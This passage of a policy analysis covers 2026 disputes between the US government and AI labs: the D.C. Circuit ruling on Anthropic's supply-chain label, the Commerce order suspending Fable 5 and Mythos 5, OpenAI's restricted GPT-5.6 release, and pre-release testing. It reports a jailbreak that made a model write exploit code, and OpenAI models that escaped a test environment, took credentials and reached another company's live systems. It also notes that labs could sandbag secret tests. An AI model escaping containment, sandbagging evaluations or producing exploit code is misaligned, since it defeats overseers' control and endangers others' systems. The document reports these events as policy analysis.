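The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these refusals had more than once stopped work government users wanted. The majority held that under the 2018 law, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Its test, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), "turns on what Anthropic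 does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch but thought this gave the military little protection, because the military will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic's training shapes each one. It also excused Hegseth from looking for milder measures in detail. It reasoned that checking every contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, so Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely.

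Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law's list begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson argued that "manipulate" must mean something similarly deceptive. On the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

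Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply chain security better. Nearly every software company decides what its product will refuse to do, so if an openly declared refusal counts as manipulation, an official could find the same risk in almost any supplier. But the majority's broad reading has a basis in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it had written "an adversary".

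The different definitions explain much of the difference between the rulings, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about free speech, which the definitions do not explain. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Lin found that officials had done so, citing Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's statement in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

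The order of events gives the D.C. Circuit some support. Hegseth demanded the term from every supplier in January and threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Anthropic announced its refusal. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and a disagreement over one clause can't explain a ban at civilian agencies. The Pentagon probably stopped buying from Anthropic because of the refusal, while much of what the administration did beyond that was probably a response to the public argument.

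The courts also disagreed about when the government had to give Anthropic a chance to respond. Lin held that it had to do so before acting, while the D.C. Circuit held that a chance afterwards was enough. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's reply on June 3.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear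 the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a software company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while 15 supported Anthropic. The majority agreed with AFPI's main point, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how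 to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Company limits on military use also create practical problems. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, the military would have to check every plan against all five. The appeals court majority also worried that an overly constrained model would shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

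In Anthropic's favor, no company has to sell to the military, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also knew its product's weaknesses better than the buyer did. Manufacturers commonly tell customers what a product is not safe for, and an engine maker that refused to approve its engine above a certain temperature would not be claiming the right to command the Air Force.

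That comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability, so the two sides could in principle have agreed on a test that Claude had to pass first. It works less well for surveillance. Claude may already be quite good at sorting Americans' personal data, and a better model would worry Anthropic more. Its objection to surveillance was a political judgment that the law permits too much. Employees and customers may reasonably want a company to make such judgments, but it can't claim special expertise in them.

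The two positions are mostly compatible. If each side insists on its own terms, the government can buy elsewhere and the company loses the sale. Anthropic made this point to the D.C. Circuit in May, and Lin's order likewise left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit judges worried about the technology itself, which Rao called "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's argument is a strong reason to stop buying Claude, and perhaps to keep contractors from building it into weapons, but not to stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

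Rao raises a serious AI safety concern. Developers can't fully explain why their models behave as they do, and tests can miss a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government admitted in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model, so replacing it with another does little to reduce the risk. A buyer worried about hidden behavior would ask all its suppliers for more testing and more access to their training methods.

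### What changed at the labs

Before the deadline, the Pentagon got most of what it asked for, as Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the talks. After the deadline, the Pentagon got nothing more, although L had become enormous. Anthropic said that dropping the last two restrictions would erode the purpose for which it was founded.

Courts also reduced p quickly, with Judge Lin issuing an injunction 27 days after Hegseth's post. The government's lawyers suggested a further reason not to give in when they told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever contract it signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. If so, the threat was badly designed, because a threat can change a company's behavior only if the company expects to escape punishment by complying. Hegseth's own ultimatum had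 been clearer that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting the term.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. However, Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for help, and it assumed that the government-wide ban and the boycott would stand. Both were blocked within a month.

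The company's overall sales kept growing. It went public in November, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). This shows that a lab can lose the Pentagon as a customer and still prosper. It doesn't show that the original threat was empty, because Lin's injunction was in force for most of that time.

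The other three labs accepted the Pentagon's wording, with different additions:

- **xAI** agreed in February, before Anthropic's deadline, to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes.
- **OpenAI** announced a classified agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. It also allows all lawful purposes, but says OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using them for domestic surveillance of Americans.
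- **Google** signed a classified agreement in April that reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. It says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the Pentagon's own policy. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out autonomous weapons. A future secretary could also rewrite the policy. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

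OpenAI's limits are looser than Anthropic's, but they may protect people more because OpenAI may be able to check whether they are followed. It said it would run the models in its own cloud, with its own filters and with engineers who have security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI has some chance of noticing a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had only a promise.

The Pentagon also made it harder for labs to refuse its demands. In May Michael said it would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Park Chung-hee's officials kept at least two firms in most South Korean industries for a similar reason. With several labs on its classified networks, the Pentagon can drop one without losing much, so its next threat will be more believable. That would help if it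 ever demanded stronger safeguards, but it also weakens a lab that wants to keep its own safeguards.

A source in the contracting industry told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW in April that other companies feared losing work because of their past decisions or public positions, Washington Technology reported. Export controls on new models added to the worry. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

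Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use it. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying it. It will be hard for a government to keep punishing a lab if it wants to use the lab's best model.

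### Contract terms across the government

The standard terms that agencies use in contracts may matter more in the long run than public disputes, since few contracts lead to one. Their sources include the White House budget office, the GSA and, since June 2026, a national security memorandum called NSPM-11.

The White House's rules for buying AI first targeted political bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the budget office told agencies to write this into their contracts and to ask suppliers for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and its limits. A supplier that broke the neutrality terms and did not fix the problem could have to pay the cost of removing its model. The documents could also help a buyer judge safety, but nothing in the order makes a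 model harder to misuse.

In March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for civilian contracts. The clause would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and prohibit the system from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. This would extend the Pentagon's demand to agencies that run hospitals, schools and tax offices.

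A rule against refusals could also weaken protections unrelated to military policy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Scientists who study dangerous diseases have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should not answer. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for that work. A contract could require a version suited to an agency's staff without forbidding refusals in general. Under a general ban, anyone who stole an employee's password might get a model with fewer safeguards.

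In the defense authorization act of December 2025, Congress asked for something closer to a safety requirement. It told the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers, covering dangers such as model theft, tampering and untrustworthy employees. It suggested building on the Pentagon's cybersecurity program, which already requires many contractors to pass an assessment by an outside firm. If that requirement were extended to AI labs, an outside firm would audit how well each lab protects its model files.

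Under the existing program, however, the contractor chooses and pays its assessor. The Pentagon could instead assign and pay the assessors at little cost, as researchers did with Gujarat's pollution auditors. It could also send the results to an official who is not responsible for deploying the model, as the Navy does with submarine certification.

Audits suit the Pentagon's modest buying power better than most safety demands do. A lab that earns $20 million a year in profit from a Pentagon contract would accept a $5 million audit if it thought refusing carried more than a 25 percent chance of losing the contract. It would not accept a major release delay that cost $50 million, even if refusing meant certainly losing that year's profit. Once a lab improves the security of its model files for the Pentagon, its other customers also benefit, because the same files are often used in the products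 it sells them.

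## Stopping or delaying a release: the US interventions of June 2026

Losing a Pentagon contract would cost a large AI lab too little to make it accept a long delay. In June 2026 the US government used other means to hold up leading models from two labs. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. Later that month White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, and OpenAI agreed without an order. Officials had much the same worry in both cases, that the models could help people break into computer systems, but they formally threatened only Anthropic with penalties.

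### The order to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

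Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

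Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs an export license for a named product. They take effect at once, without the public consultation usual for a new regulation. Commerce had fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

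Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national use either model, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details.

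Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and every foreigner who got through could have put the company in breach. So it shut the models off for everyone that night. In the compliance condition, C < p × L, C, the business lost from Anthropic's two best models, was large. But p was close to 1, because anyone abroad could see whether Fable 5 still worked, and L included criminal charges.

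### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. The State of AI reports that Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, led the talks while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background.

On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of more than 100 approved companies and institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a filter.

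Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again from July 1. According to DW, he wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the behavior Amazon had reported.

### Why OpenAI agreed to a request

Two White House offices, one for science and technology policy and the other for cybersecurity (the Office of the National Cyber Director), wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

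OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

Altman had also spoken with Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the call as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 without the agencies' approval. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but in both, Lutnick expected approval before the release.

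The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, and the public got the model on July 9. A White House official objected to reports that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and pointed to Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licenses.

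No law required OpenAI to wait, as the official said, but officials were approving its customers one at a time. Lutnick had also just shown what could happen to a lab that released a model he considered unsafe. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). Japan's industry ministry had similarly used its control over imports to back its administrative guidance.

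OpenAI could also use the order to Anthropic to estimate roughly what might happen if it defied the government. Suppose it expected a similar order to take GPT-5.6 off the market for 18 days. Waiting meant a delay of 13 days between the start of the preview and the public release. If every lost day hurt OpenAI equally, waiting would be better only if the chance of an order was above 13/18, or 72 percent. But withdrawing a model that customers already use probably hurts more per day than releasing it late. If it hurts three times as much, the threshold falls to 13/54, or 24 percent. OpenAI could easily have thought the risk was that high two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

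OpenAI also had a longer-term reason to cooperate. Agencies were still designing the voluntary testing process, and the company wanted a say in it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited preview a short-term step and said that this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

### What each lab changed

Both labs had done a lot of safety work before the government intervened, so the intervention can explain only part of what they later announced.

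| | Already done or planned | After the government acted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards | Broad filters against hacking requests | A filter aimed at the reported jailbreak |
| Anthropic's testing | Government and private tests before launch | Tests of the old and new safeguards by CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center |
| Anthropic's release | Fable 5 public from June 9 | Fable 5 unavailable until July 1 |
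| OpenAI's safeguards | Filters, account reviews and training to refuse hacking requests | "Many changes", which Altman did not name |
| OpenAI's testing | Automated attacks, outside testers and previews for officials | More CAISI tests, with OpenAI's experts in Washington to answer questions |
| OpenAI's release | A broad release, possibly in stages | About 20 approved companies first, then the public on July 9 |

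The clearest change in a safeguard is Anthropic's new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic worked on the filter with the government after the order. The company probably would not have built it so quickly otherwise, because it considered the behavior routine defensive work.

The filter may have improved safety only slightly, because every other model Anthropic tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code from Amazon's report. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders with Amazon's report could check the result.

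Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. When asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. CAISI may have thought that the safeguards were strong but that even a small gap was too dangerous. But if it thought the old safeguards were good enough, the order had little technical basis.

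Some of Anthropic's other promises extended older work. It had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and in June it offered earlier access to some future models, as well as computing power and staff for the government's tests. It also began monitoring around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs and how easily people can find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides might have settled in a day what took them more than two weeks.

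The evidence of safer models is much weaker for OpenAI. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reports Altman's statement that the company made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. These could have been new safeguards or just different launch arrangements. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the models themselves had changed, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions. OpenAI had already described its main safeguards on June 26, along with the more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated attacks against them.

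OpenAI's release plan did change. It had thought it might need to release GPT-5.6 in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Since some delay was possible anyway, the government probably caused less than the full 13-day delay.

Officials had a specific jailbreak for Anthropic to fix, whereas their reported concern about GPT-5.6 was its general hacking ability. The two cases therefore don't show that orders produce safeguards while requests produce only delays.

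### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license for a product if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

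Both provisions cover exports and similar transfers, and using Fable 5 probably involves neither. When a user in Toronto asks a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server, often in the United States. Commerce treated remote use of software as not being an export in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

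A different rule covers foreigners inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rule does not treat sharing a finished program as a release, even though people can work backward from the program to its source code.

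Commerce has a better argument for controlling what the model writes. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for a cyberattack. On that theory, Commerce could perhaps stop Fable 5 from writing attack code for foreigners, but it would have trouble justifying barring a Canadian lawyer from using the model to review contracts. Commerce has its strongest case for barring foreign employees from handling the weights, although this could remove some of the people best able to fix a jailbreak.

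The order in Lutnick's letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular ones. A ban limited to a few countries might not have worked, because a spy could claim to be from somewhere else.

On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked what evidence Commerce had and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be true of ordinary is-informed letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the act's power over emerging technologies, which has its own procedure. An export control expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never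 used that power before.

The order therefore probably went beyond what the law allows, at least for ordinary users, though a judge might hesitate to overrule officials on national security.

### What review a firm can get

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a license and, if Commerce refuses, appeal within the department. Getting a court to review the order is harder because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds what Congress authorized, but in 2025 the Supreme Court stressed that the second argument rarely succeeds.

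Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The American company had employees in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act and that federal law protects the free flow of information across borders. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which would have left a judge little to block.

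Even a fast court ruling might have come too late. Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation 17 days after suing, and the June 2026 order lasted 18 days. OpenAI would have had a harder time suing, because it had agreed to a request and had no order to challenge.

### Speed and secrecy

The best argument for an immediate order is that rulemaking takes months, and attackers anywhere can use a dangerous jailbreak while the flawed model stays online. The model's developer also loses money by withdrawing it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

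Whether this order was justified depends largely on what officials were trying to prevent. If they wanted to stop models from adding to what attackers could already do, Amazon's jailbreak was a poor reason to act, since weaker models could do the same things. If they objected to any model with dangerous hacking abilities, they should have restricted several others as well. Hoefer notes that officials never published a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

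The government could have acted quickly without so much secrecy. The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to recall dangerous food, but must first give it a chance to do so voluntarily and must offer a hearing within two days of the order. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model immediately but require them to explain why within days. They could keep the details of the jailbreak secret while publishing the legal basis for the order and what the lab had to fix.

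Anthropic's conflict with the administration made it reasonable to suspect that officials were treating the company unequally. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. Still, they made that request before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that, by one account, the government had already approved.

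The difference may have been due more to timing than to friendship, because Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon's report reached officials. But Altman could discuss the release directly with two cabinet secretaries, and a small startup probably could not. Officials also gave about 20 companies a head start on their competitors by approving them for GPT-5.6. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government chose them for their security or their connections. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

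Amazon's part is another reason for openness, since it invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". A published technical finding would have better protected against a company using a safety complaint to hurt a rival, though Amazon may simply have been acting as a responsible partner should.

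The order also took a useful tool away from defenders. Mythos had found 23,019 software problems, 6,202 of them serious, according to InfoQ (2026). More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any right to compensation. They suggest, among other things, that such countries keep models with published weights as a backup.

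### After June

The next order of this kind may be easier to issue. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026). If it learns to sort users reliably by nationality, it could cut off foreigners while still serving Americans. Officials would then worry less about angering American customers, but foreign customers would have more reason to look for other providers.

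On September 1, Anthropic released two versions, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It had done the same with the previous models before the government intervened, so the September release is not evidence that the June order changed its approach.

### What neither method can stop

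Export controls can work on a hosted model because the developer can shut off everyone's access at once, as Anthropic did within hours. The R Street Institute is mistaken about these models when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. Its objection is much stronger for models with published weights. Commerce could order the developer to take down its own copy, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

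The government could try to stop an American lab from publishing a model's weights. Export law fits weights better than remote access, because weights are the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so officials would have to act before publication and might still face a legal fight. They have no comparable power over a lab in China. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, and Lutnick could not have shut it off.

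The July tests of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also included a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. This lead makes control over hosted models useful. Orders that push foreign customers toward open models could help those models catch up, which would make that control less useful.

Delaying a release also does not prevent harm from a model the lab is still using internally. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment. They obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards as part of a test.

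## Government testing of models before release

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its general release. The US government does this mainly through CAISI, a small center in the Commerce Department, and the British government through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither body can force a lab to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. Labs have fixed flaws that government testers found, but there is little sign that a test alone has ever delayed a release.

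The government renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was calling it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### How a test works

A test begins with an agreement between the agency and the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow testing on classified systems, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

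The lab then gives the testers access to the model. They can try to break the finished model's safeguards, and labs also frequently give CAISI a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers need both, because a finished model that refuses to write attack code may be well protected or may just be bad at writing it. The unprotected version shows what a criminal could do with the model after a successful jailbreak or a theft of its weights. Some labs also share internal documents, such as descriptions of how their filters work, so that testers don't waste days working this out themselves.

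How much the testers find depends on how long they have. In an invented example, a team would need ten days on average to find a certain flaw and is equally likely to find it on any day. The lab needs the last seven days before launch to repair it. If the team gets *t* days in total, the chance of a repair before launch is

1 − e^(−(t − 7)/10)

With ten days, the chance of finding and fixing the flaw is 26 percent, and with 30 days it is 90 percent. But for a flaw that takes 100 days to find on average, the chance is only 21 percent with 30 days and 56 percent with 90. Hiring more testers helps almost as much as allowing more time. A team three times as large, if it worked three times as fast, would raise the 30-day chance for the harder flaw from 21 to 50 percent.

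After a test, the testers report their findings to the lab. The lab doesn't have to act on them, and NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI also shares its work with a group of experts from other agencies, but the public rarely sees the results of tests on unreleased models.

### From a reporting duty to a voluntary test

American labs once had a legal duty to tell the government about their tests. On October 30, 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

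Biden's order did not let officials test the models themselves or block a release because of test results. But it was easy to follow, since the labs already had the information, and the government would at least learn about models it had never asked to see. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place because they did not depend on the order.

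Interest in testing grew again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced models on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called Trump. The unsigned draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The final version cut this to 30 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

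Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models," meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

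Under the order, a lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That period ends when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. A lab that offered only three days would also comply.

The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI. It gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

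On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was finished, and the White House invited companies to discuss it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the framework. It also did not say what the tests would measure or when companies would start using them, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that nothing had changed by September 10.

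The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or badly if it wanted to stay below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about deadlines, confidentiality and what happens after a bad result. If those are secret too, a startup that was not invited to the White House can't tell what officials expect of it, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab has met those expectations.

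### What exactly is voluntary

Under the June order, the lab makes nearly every decision:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to ask if a model is covered | The lab |
| Whether the model is covered | The director of the NSA |
| Whether to give the government access, and for how long up to 30 days | The lab |
| Which trusted partners get the model early | The lab and the government together |
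| Whether to fix what the testers find | The lab |
| When to release the model | The lab |

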